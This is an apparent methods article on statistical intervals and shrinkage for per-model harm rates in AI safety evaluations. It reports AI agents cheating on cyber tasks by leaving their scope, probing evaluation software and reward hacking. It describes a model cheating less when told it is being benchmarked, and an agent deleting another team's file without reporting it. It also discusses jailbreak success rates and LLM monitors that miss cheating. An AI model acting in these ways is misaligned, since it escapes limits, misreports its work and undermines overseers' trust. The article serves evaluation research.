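# Shrinkage estimates of per-model harm rates in small AI safety evaluations

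## Harm rates measured on small samples

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests that measures how often an AI model does something harmful. Developers, government institutes and outside companies run these evaluations and usually report the results in a table with one percentage per model. The percentage is the share of tests in which the model gave in to an attack, broke the rules of its task or completed a dangerous piece of work. It is often based on few tests, sometimes ten or twenty, so part of the difference between any two models comes from chance. Shrinkage is a family of statistical methods meant to reduce this error by moving each model's percentage toward a value common to all the models. Whether it suits safety tables depends partly on where the percentages come from and how uncertain they are.

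### What the tests count and who scores them

In a jailbreak test, the tester disguises a request that the model should refuse, or embeds it in a chain of argument, and records whether the model supplies the forbidden material. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often a single attempt extracts help with chemical weapons from each of 54 models. The rate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

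A dangerous-capability test counts successes at a task that would do damage in the real world. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tested two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

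Tests of misbehaviour count the runs in which a model, given a legitimate task with stated limits, breaks those limits without being prompted to. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the scoring without doing the intended task.

Some outcomes are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the model either finds a hidden string of characters or does not. Identifying cheating takes judgement. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a second language model as a monitor to read each run from start to finish and label it. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand. It may still miss cases, so AISI calls its results lower bounds. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a language-model judge with hidden unit tests, a check for edited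 test files and human review in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of reward hacking in programming. They found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. In one of its public jailbreak contests, Gray Swan used a panel of judges and required an exploit to work on every one of several test cases.

Samples stay small because observations are expensive. An agent test lets a model work through many steps in a simulated network or code base. Somebody has to build that environment, pay for the computing and often read the transcripts, as AISI does by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. Expert-written material is also expensive. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the example of CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal documents whose labelling cost an estimated $2 million. They also point to FrontierMath, which has about 300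 problems in 23 categories, some of which hold fewer than three. Counts can be far larger than in long agent runs when an attempt takes only one typed message. Gray Swan lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million messages from contest participants.

### The harm rate and the raw rate

A model's harm rate is the probability that it produces the harmful outcome under a stated test procedure and scoring rule. Testers observe only the raw rate, x/n, where x is the number of harmful outcomes and n is the number of tests.

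A model's measured harm rate depends on the test procedure and the scoring, so two different rates for the same model can both be correct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on an in-progress benchmark that peralice describes, but its rate on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking is 4.1%.

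Suppose now that the n tests are independent and that each has the same probability p of a harmful outcome. The count x then follows a binomial distribution, and the raw rate has a sampling variance of

p(1 − p)/n.

The standard error of a measured harm rate is the square root of its variance. For a harm rate of 10%, it is 6.7 percentage points with 20 tests and 1.4 points with 475. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

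### Intervals for small counts

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. The tester computes the standard error using the raw rate in place of the unknown true rate p, then takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the raw rate as the 95% interval.

This method fails when 20 tests produce no harmful outcomes. The estimated variance is 0 × 1/20, or zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model is harmless. With 1 harmful outcome in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and the lower end is also negative for counts of 2 and 3. A model with a true harm rate of 5% produces no harmful outcomes in 20 tests 36% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Summing the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain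 5% gives a coverage of about 64%, rather than the nominal 95%.

Three other intervals avoid the collapse. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the raw rate, but computes the standard error from the candidate p. A candidate of 10% has a respectable standard error even when the observed count is zero. With z = 1.96 the limits are

[x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

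The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every harm rate p for which the probability of observing x or more harmful outcomes and the probability of observing x or fewer are both at least 2.5%, where x is the observed count. It does not use the normal approximation. For 0 harmful outcomes in 20, the upper limit solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible harm rates that is set before the tests. If all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely under the prior, the distribution after x harmful responses in n tests is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

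| Method | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The Bayesian interval for a zero count leaves out zero itself only because it cuts 2.5% from each end.

When no test produces a harmful outcome, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the harm rate. A model with harm rate p passes n tests without a harmful outcome with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty clean tests thus give a 95% upper limit of roughly 15% (13.9% without the approximation), and an upper limit of 1% requires about 300 clean tests. The rule gives a lower figure than the table because its limit is one-sided, with the whole 5%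 in one tail.

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tests), then repeated this with five random seeds. For each dataset, they checked whether each method's interval contained the true rate. The 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 tests, and less often on smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also fell short of its stated coverage. It cannot help with a zero count, because resampling twenty zeros always gives twenty zeros. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true rate more often than stated. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson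 or Bayesian interval.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most of those rates are far from 0 and 1, and the normal approximation is more accurate there, but many rates in safety tables are near zero. For a true rate of 2% and 100 tests, the normal interval's coverage, calculated from the binomial probabilities, is about 87%.

Small samples also make comparisons between models less reliable. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 completed attacks runs from 5.7% to 51.0%, and that for Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. Bowyer and colleagues suggest computing the probability that one model's rate exceeds the other's. With uniform priors, the probability that Mythos Preview has the higher completion rate is 68%, which is weak support for any ranking.

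### The AISI study of cheating

Two sets of results from 2026 show what real tables of harm rates look like. AISI published the first in July. In its cyber tasks, a model must find a flag by hacking within a stated scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model at any point left that scope or broke the rules as a shortcut to the goal. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

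The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives a percentage for each of five models and the denominator, 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds one count, 67 of 475 for GPT-5.4. The other four counts can be calculated from the percentages, because only one whole number out of 475 rounds to each. Neither AISI's text nor the two press reports give a confidence interval. The Wilson intervals below treat each model's 475 runs as independent.

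| Model | Cheating runs of 475 | Raw rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

475 runs is a lot for agent testing, but most neighbouring rows still overlap heavily, though GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, at the two ends, do not.

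None of these intervals accounts for scoring errors. If the monitor missed one in five cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's actual cheating rate in the sample would be 17.6%, just outside the interval. An error of that size would matter as much as the sampling error, and more runs would not reduce it.

### Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark

The second set is newer and much more spread out. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, and the one for reward hacking covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another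 team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

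The exact denominator is harder to determine. Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each would make 125 runs, but a score built from 125 equally weighted runs would be a multiple of 0.8%, and neither 1.1% nor 4.1% is. Some scenarios presumably have several variants, so the scores are averages of scenario rates. The count x cannot be recovered from these averages, and the binomial intervals do not strictly apply.

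Gray Swan publishes its own intervals, and the one for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. That width of 6.6 points implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is what a raw rate of 4.1% would have after roughly 140 independent runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% were as informative as a rate from 140 independent runs, which is a guess, its Wilson interval would be about 0.2% to 4.1%. The order of the models near the top of the table is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to chance.

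### Repeated runs of one scenario

The binomial formula assumes that runs are independent, but five runs of the same scenario are correlated. If a scenario has an obvious loophole, a model that exploits it once will probably do so again, and if it has none, five clean runs provide little more information than one. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated in about 10% of runs on the benchmark that peralice describes, but its rate was near zero in almost every environment, and most of the cheating occurred in two. On a benchmark without those two environments, the model would have appeared to cheat rarely, if ever.

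Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect. Let k be the number of scenarios, m the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the raw rate is then

[p(1 − p)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

and the second bracket is the design effect. When ρ is 0 it equals 1 and the binomial formula holds. When ρ is 1 it equals m, so that all the repeats together are worth one run per scenario. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. However large m becomes, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ/k. With 25 scenarios, a harm rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, unlimited repeats would still leave a standard error of 3.3 points. Only new scenarios bring it down.

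The effect on the AISI table depends on the number of separate tasks, which AISI's text does not state. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Since 95 times five is 475, five runs of each task is a plausible guess. On that guess, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 3 and an effective sample of 158. GPT-5.4's interval widens to 9.5% to 20.4% and Mythos Preview's to 4.5% to 13.0%. These intervals overlap, so the one clear separation in the table disappears. This may overstate the uncertainty in the comparison if all five models faced the same tasks, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks would be common to them and cancel when one rate is subtracted from another.

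The standard error depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the estimate is meant to measure, so the estimand must be chosen first. If it is GPT-5.4's cheating rate on precisely these tasks, AISI's choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The design effect then drops out, and the variance is smaller than the binomial one because it is multiplied by 1 − ρ. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.4's standard error is 1.1 points for these tasks and 2.8 points for tasks of this kind in general. Safety reports usually imply the general rate, since the concern is cheating beyond these 95 puzzles.

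Corrections for clustering exist, but they too can be less reliable on small samples. The usual one, the clustered standard error, adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of results from the same task. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data and found that intervals built this way still missed their stated coverage when data were scarce. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task achieved the stated coverage across the sample sizes. AISI resamples both tasks and runs to compute uncertainty bands for a different measure, the length of cyber task that a model can complete reliably.

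Each interval so far uses only one model's runs, but the other models' results seem to hold some information too. The five models in the AISI study cheated in 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11.0%, and GPT-5.4, whose 14.1% is the highest of the five, is more likely than the others to owe part of its position to bad luck. Shrinkage moves each raw rate toward the common value, further when the samples are small and less far when the models plainly differ. In Bayesian terms, it replaces the uniform prior with one shaped by other models' results. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately kept to uniform priors. They grant that an informative prior can tighten the error bars, but say that getting the full benefit requires knowing the true distribution of rates, and that this knowledge is typically missing or unreliable. The case for shrinkage therefore depends on whether the results of four other models are good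 evidence about the fifth, and on who would be harmed if they are not. Shrinkage most lowers the estimate for the model with the highest raw rate, which is the one a safety report most needs to get right.

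## Uniform shrinkage in clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they build models that predict a patient's risk of disease or death. Such a model may be based on a few dozen cases, and since the 1980s statisticians have used shrinkage to make its predictions less extreme. Their experience is relevant to harm rates because they could compare the shrunken models' predictions with outcomes in large numbers of new patients, some real and many simulated.

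### Overfitting and the calibration slope

A logistic risk model converts a patient's characteristics into a probability p. With k predictors x₁ to xₖ, such as age or the size of a tumour, the model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

The left side is the log-odds of the event and the right side is the linear predictor. Standard software chooses the intercept a and the coefficients b by maximum likelihood, that is, it finds the values that make the outcomes in the dataset most probable.

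The fitted coefficients reflect chance patterns in the dataset as well as real relationships, a problem called overfitting. If the few smokers in a small study happen to do badly, the model gives smoking too large a coefficient and overstates the next smoker's risk. Individual errors go in both directions, but on balance they widen the spread of the predictions, so an overfitted model tends to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. In small samples, maximum likelihood also exaggerates logistic regression coefficients on average, even when the analyst has chosen the right predictors.

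In *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) give the example of sudden death in patients with a disease of the heart muscle. Only 42 of 3,672 patients died suddenly in the first year after assessment. A model that overstates this risk would lead doctors to implant defibrillators in people who do not need them.

Analysts usually judge how complex a model the data can support by the number of events per variable. The events are the patients with the rarer of the two outcomes, and the variables are all the coefficients the analyst considered, including any left out of the final model. A dataset with 15 deaths among 30 patients and five candidate predictors has three events per variable. A long-standing rule of thumb sets the minimum at ten. According to Pavlou and colleagues, the evidence for that rule concerns the standard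 errors of coefficients and provides little information about the reliability of predicted risks.

The calibration slope measures overfitting directly. The analyst computes the model's linear predictor for new patients, then fits a second logistic regression of their outcomes on that predictor alone. The predictor's coefficient in this regression is the calibration slope. If the slope is 1, the predictions have the right spread. If the slope is below 1, they are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are not extreme enough. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of about 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of about 25%.

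Uniform shrinkage multiplies every coefficient by the same shrinkage factor s, then resets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate. The ranking of patients by predicted risk does not change. Multiplying the linear predictor by s divides the calibration slope by s, so the ideal factor is the model's own calibration slope, which makes the new slope 1. But an analyst who has just built a model has no new patients on whom to measure the slope, and has to estimate the factor from the same data the model was overfitted to.

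### The likelihood-based factor

The best-known formula for s goes back to a 1983 paper by the statistician J. B. Copas on linear regression. Van Houwelingen (1991), in *De kunst van het voorspellen* ("The art of prediction"), explains its logic. Suppose the outcome is a continuous quantity with residual variance σ². Let Q be the true signal, the sum over all patients of the squared difference between each patient's expected outcome and the average. Estimating k coefficients adds chance error with an expected total of kσ². If the analyst multiplies the estimated coefficients by s, the expected squared error of the predictions, for patients with the same characteristics, is

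(1 − s)²Q + s²kσ².

The first term is the error from shrinking real differences between patients, and the second is the chance error that remains. The sum is smallest at

s = Q/(Q + kσ²).

Q is unknown, but the fitted model's explained sum of squares has expected value Q + kσ², because it includes both the signal and the fitted noise. Subtracting an estimate of kσ² from it gives an estimate of Q, and therefore of s.

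In 1990 Van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie carried the idea over to logistic regression. They replaced the explained sum of squares, in units of σ², with the model's likelihood-ratio chi-square:

s = (χ² − df)/χ².

Here χ² is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model that gives every patient the same risk, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of candidate coefficients. If none of the predictors were related to the outcome, χ² would still average about df. The factor is therefore the fraction of χ² above the amount expected by chance. With 5 degrees of freedom, a χ² of 20 gives a factor of 0.75 and a χ² of 50 gives 0.90.

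For logistic models, this factor is based on an analogy with the linear case, and statisticians often call it the heuristic shrinkage factor. It is still commonly used. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (Pate, Martin and Riley, 2026) describes it as the basis of widely adopted rules for how many patients a prediction study needs.

Van Houwelingen's early tests gave the factor modest support. In 500 simulated datasets of 50 observations, with one real predictor and three with no predictive value, the linear version improved on the unshrunken model 62% of the time. A study of kidney transplants showed one limit. Its final model came from stepwise selection, which keeps the predictors that look useful and drops the rest. The ideal factor was 0.64 on patients set aside for testing, but the formula had given a higher value when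 applied to the final model alone. The model had overfitted as much as one that kept every candidate predictor, so df has to count the discarded predictors too.

The formula's other limit is that it allows for chance in the sample but not for differences between populations. Dutch and Danish researchers had each built an index of survival for women with advanced ovarian cancer. The Danish index had a χ² of 103.3 on 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.94, but the ideal factor on the Dutch patients was 0.62. The Dutch index had a χ² of 67 on 7 degrees of freedom, which gives a factor of 0.90, but the ideal factor on the Danish patients was 0.83.

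### The bootstrap factor

A more laborious method estimates the calibration slope by imitation. It treats the dataset as though it were the whole population, draws artificial datasets from it, and measures how badly models built on those datasets overfit:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the same size as the dataset, taken with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others are missing.
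2. Repeat the whole modelling process on the bootstrap sample, including any selection of predictors, and estimate new coefficients.
3. Use those coefficients to compute a linear predictor for every patient in the original dataset.
4. Fit a logistic regression of the original outcomes on that linear predictor and record its coefficient, which is a calibration slope.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a few hundred times. The average of the recorded slopes is the shrinkage factor s.
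6. Multiply the coefficients of the original model by s and re-estimate the intercept.

Step 2 deals with the problem in the kidney study, because each artificial analysis repeats the selection used in the real one. The result is also an average over hundreds of resampled datasets, whereas the likelihood-based factor depends on a single χ².

### Firth's correction

David Firth proposed a different remedy in 1993. His method aims at the small-sample exaggeration of the coefficients and never estimates a shrinkage factor. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(b), it maximises

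ℓ(b) + ½ log |I(b)|,

where I(b) is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and the bars denote its determinant. The information is greatest when predicted risks are near one half and falls towards zero as they approach 0 or 1. The added term therefore penalises extreme predictions.

The effect is easiest to see in a model without predictors, which estimates a single rate. With x events in n tests, the estimate becomes (x + ½)/(n + 1), as if the data contained half an extra event and half an extra non-event. Twenty tests without a harmful outcome then give an estimate of 2.4% instead of 0%. The method also pulls the average predicted risk towards one half, so analysts who want predictions usually re-estimate the intercept afterwards to correct this.

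The penalty in Firth's correction has a fixed strength, so the analyst doesn't have to tune or estimate it. Its influence fades as the sample grows, and in most datasets it shrinks coefficients much less than the uniform factors do.

### Sixty simulated scenarios

Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, compared ordinary maximum likelihood with seven shrinkage methods. Besides the two uniform factors and Firth's correction, these included ridge regression and the LASSO. Both subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, based on the squares of the coefficients in ridge regression and on their absolute values in the LASSO. The LASSO can shrink a coefficient to zero and so drop a predictor. A tuning parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst normally chooses it by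 cross-validation. For each candidate λ, the analyst fits the model on nine tenths of the data, scores it on the remaining tenth and repeats this for all ten parts, then keeps the λ with the best total score.

The 60 scenarios combined five values of events per variable (3, 5, 10, 20 and 50), three sets of predictors (five real, ten real, or five real and five worthless), two correlations between predictors (0 and 0.5) and two event rates (10% and 50%). For each scenario, Van Calster and colleagues created a population of one million patients with known risks and drew 1,000 datasets from it. They fitted every method to each dataset and measured the calibration slope on a second population of one million, which leaves almost no measurement error in the slope. In scenarios with five real predictors, three of those predictors were weak (a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of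 the event by 1.22), one was moderate (1.65) and one was strong (2.23).

Shrinkage worked on average. Every other method raised the median slope above that of maximum likelihood, bringing it closer to 1 or past it. The bootstrap factor usually came closest to 1. Ridge regression gave median slopes above 1 when events were few, and Firth's correction improved on maximum likelihood only slightly.

The slopes of individual datasets, however, varied more after shrinkage than before it in most scenarios, and only Firth's correction consistently reduced the variation. Van Calster and colleagues combined the average error and the variation in one number, the root mean squared distance of the slope's logarithm from zero. Zero is the logarithm of the ideal slope, 1, and using logarithms treats slopes of 0.5 and 2 as equally bad. The table gives this distance for five uncorrelated real predictors and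 an event rate of 50%.

| Events per variable | Patients | No shrinkage | Likelihood-based factor | Bootstrap factor | Firth's correction | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

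A distance of 1.25 corresponds to a slope that is wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and 1.69 to a factor of about 5.4. With 30 or 50 patients, the likelihood-based formula therefore made calibration worse than not shrinking at all. This is probably partly because s falls towards zero when χ² is close to df. A χ² of 6 on 5 degrees of freedom gives a shrinkage factor of 0.17, which multiplies the calibration slope by six. I estimate roughly that χ² in the 30-patient datasets averages about 11 with a standard deviation of nearly 6, so values this low must have been common.

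The bootstrap factor and Firth's correction did better than maximum likelihood in all 60 scenarios on this measure. The results are therefore more favorable to shrinkage than the paper's title might suggest. They also show that shrinkage does not solve the problem of a small sample, since a distance of 0.94 still means a slope that is typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. Van Calster and colleagues advise collecting more data, considering fewer predictors or not building a model.

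They also give a clinical case, a model published in 2005 that used ultrasound findings to tell malignant ovarian tumours from benign ones before surgery. Its developers considered 52 coefficients using data from 754 patients, 191 of whom had a malignancy, which is 3.7 events per variable. The final model kept 12 predictors without any shrinkage. Despite these reasons to expect overfitting, the calibration slope on 312 further patients was 1.09, so the predictions were slightly too cautious. The likelihood-based shrinkage factor would have been 0.89, and applying it would have raised the slope to 1.22. The measured slope is uncertain because only 75 of the 312 patients had malignancies, so the case illustrates the risk that shrinkage worsens calibration but is weak evidence of the size of that risk.

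### Why the formula shrinks exaggerated results least

Van Calster and colleagues also compared the shrinkage that each method applied to a dataset with the shrinkage that would have brought the slope to exactly 1. Across the 1,000 datasets of a scenario, the two were typically negatively correlated, so the datasets that needed the most shrinkage tended to get the least. Van Houwelingen (2001), in *Shrinkage and Penalized Likelihood as Methods to Improve Predictive Accuracy*, had already noticed this in a small simulation of uniform shrinkage factors and found it surprising.

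This happens because the shrinkage factor rises with χ². When a sample exaggerates the effects of the predictors by chance, the model appears to fit very well and χ² is large, so the factor is near 1 and the exaggerated coefficients barely change. When chance hides part of the real effects, χ² is small, and the formula shrinks coefficients that were already too small.

A worked example, using a linear model with five predictors and a known residual variance, shows how strong this can be. The true effects, taken together, lie 3.16 standard errors from zero, so they contribute 3.16² = 10 to χ². Chance contributes another 5 on average, one for each coefficient, which makes the best constant shrinkage factor 10/15, or 0.67. One component of the chance error lies along the true effects and makes them all look stronger or weaker in proportion. The other four components are at right angles to the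 true effects and create false effects. In the table, the false effects stay at their expected contribution of 4, and only the component along the true effects changes.

| Chance error along the true effects | χ² | Ideal factor | Factor from the formula | Slope after the formula | Slope after a constant 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 standard error | 21.3 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| None | 14.0 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
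| −1 standard error | 8.7 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

The ideal factor rises from the first row to the last, while the factor from the formula falls. More noise at right angles has the same effect, since it raises χ² without making the predictions more accurate.

The negative correlation also accounts for the extra variation between datasets. The logarithm of the slope after shrinkage is the logarithm of the slope before it minus log s, so its variance is

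var(log slope before) + var(log s) − 2 cov(log slope before, log s).

With a negative covariance, the last term increases the variance, on top of the variance of log s. If the factor followed the ideal one, the covariance would be positive and the last term would reduce the variance. A constant factor would add no variance, as the last column of the table illustrates, but choosing the constant requires knowing how strong the true effects are.

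Firth's correction was again the exception, with a consistently positive correlation. Its penalty depends on how extreme the fitted risks are, so a sample that exaggerates the effects gets a stronger correction. The correction is small, however, so the method performs reliably but doesn't remove much of the overfitting.

The same reasoning holds when the formula is applied to a table of AI models. Each model's deviation from the average takes the place of a coefficient, and a table that by chance exaggerates the differences between models will receive too little shrinkage.

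### How uncertain the factor is

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured the uncertainty of the shrinkage factor in individual datasets. They built two models to predict blood pressure one year ahead in patients with hypertension, one for those at low cardiovascular risk and one for those at high risk, and a third to predict lung function in children. For each model, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and recorded the average factor and the range of the middle 95% of values. They then repeated this on smaller subsets of the patients.

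| Model | Patients | Average factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, low risk | 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| The same | 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| The same | 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |
| Blood pressure, high risk | 253 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.10 |
| The same | 50 | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.10 |
| Lung function in children | 654 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

The range of the shrinkage factor is narrow only when the factor is close to 1, where shrinkage makes little difference. The range depends on the strength of the predictors as well as the number of patients. The four predictors in the lung model explain about 81% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 23% for the seven predictors in the low-risk blood pressure model. Even with 20 children, the lung model's factor stayed between roughly 0.9 and 1.1.

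For a single patient, the difference can be large. If the unshrunken low-risk model, built on 50 patients, predicts a blood pressure 20 mmHg above the average, a factor of 0.43 reduces the excess to 8.6 mmHg and a factor of 1.21 raises it to 24.2 mmHg. When Riley and colleagues applied both ends of the range to their patients, the two predictions differed by more than 10 mmHg for ten of the 50 patients, but for only seven when all 262 were used.

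Riley and colleagues added a simulation with 20 predictors, 15 of which had no predictive value, and between 100 and 1,000 patients. In the smallest datasets, some methods produced calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. When overfitting was severe, the bootstrap shrinkage factor varied considerably less than the likelihood-based one, which agrees with the results of Van Calster and colleagues. Riley and colleagues warn that shrinkage is no "carte blanche" for small samples and recommend using it when the dataset is large enough that the expected factor is at least 0.9.

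In *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021) tested whether shrinkage is still worthwhile at the recommended sample size. They used eight scenarios, each with ten candidate predictors and 500 simulated datasets. The sample-size rule sets s to 0.9 in the likelihood-based formula and solves for the number of patients, given a guess at how much variation the predictors will explain. With a cautious guess, the minimum is 898 patients when 20% have the event and 749 when half do.

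With 749 patients and ten real predictors, the median slope was 0.93 under maximum likelihood, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.79 and 1.11. The likelihood-based factor moved the median to 0.99 (0.83 to 1.20) and the bootstrap factor to 1.00 (0.84 to 1.20), while Firth's correction gave 0.95 (0.81 to 1.13). Centring the slopes barely increased their relative spread at this sample size, as the ratio of the upper to the lower limit rose from 1.41 without shrinkage to 1.43 with the bootstrap factor. The spread increased more in scenarios where a more optimistic guess had led to smaller samples. In one of them, the range went from 0.68 to 1.12 without shrinkage to 0.75 to 1.32 with the bootstrap factor. Across all eight scenarios, the bootstrap factor had a smaller root mean squared error in the slope than maximum likelihood. Ridge regression and the LASSO usually had a slightly larger one,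 and never a clearly smaller one.

Results were similar for 28,859 patients in an American intensive care unit, of whom 3,316 died in hospital. Without shrinkage, a model built on all of them had a slope of 0.99 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.03) after bootstrap correction for overfitting. A model built on a random subset of 2,590 patients, the minimum that the rule allows, had a slope of 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05), which the likelihood-based shrinkage factor raised to 0.99 (0.82 to 1.16). Martin and colleagues recommend using shrinkage at this sample size and publishing a plot of how much the factor and the slope vary between bootstrap samples. They would treat a model with caution if the slopes often fall outside 0.9 to 1.1, even if the average is perfect.

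### Better tuning and more flexible shrinkage

Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, traced part of the poor record of ridge regression and the LASSO to the use of cross-validation to choose the shrinkage strength, λ. Ten-fold cross-validation chooses λ on training sets that each hold 90% of the data. Smaller datasets need more shrinkage, so the chosen λ is too large for the full dataset.

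Their modified tuning method first enlarges the data by drawing 1,000 patients with replacement from the original 900, so that each training set in the cross-validation again contains 900. It repeats this process 100 times and keeps the λ with the lowest average prediction error. Bootstrap tuning, a similar method, fits the model to bootstrap samples and scores each λ on the original data. The two methods gave almost identical results, and both produced smaller and more stable penalties than ordinary cross-validation.

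Pavlou and colleagues called a model well calibrated if its slope on new data lay between 0.9 and 1.1. In their main scenario, with the recommended 900 patients and 12 predictors, five of which actually predicted the outcome, maximum likelihood produced a well-calibrated model in 46% of datasets. Ridge regression and the LASSO with modified tuning did so in about 65%, as did the old bootstrap uniform shrinkage factor. With 680 patients, the figures were 35% for maximum likelihood and 53% for the other methods. The modified tuning therefore fixed the penalised methods, but they did no better than the bootstrap factor, which is simpler and had not needed fixing.

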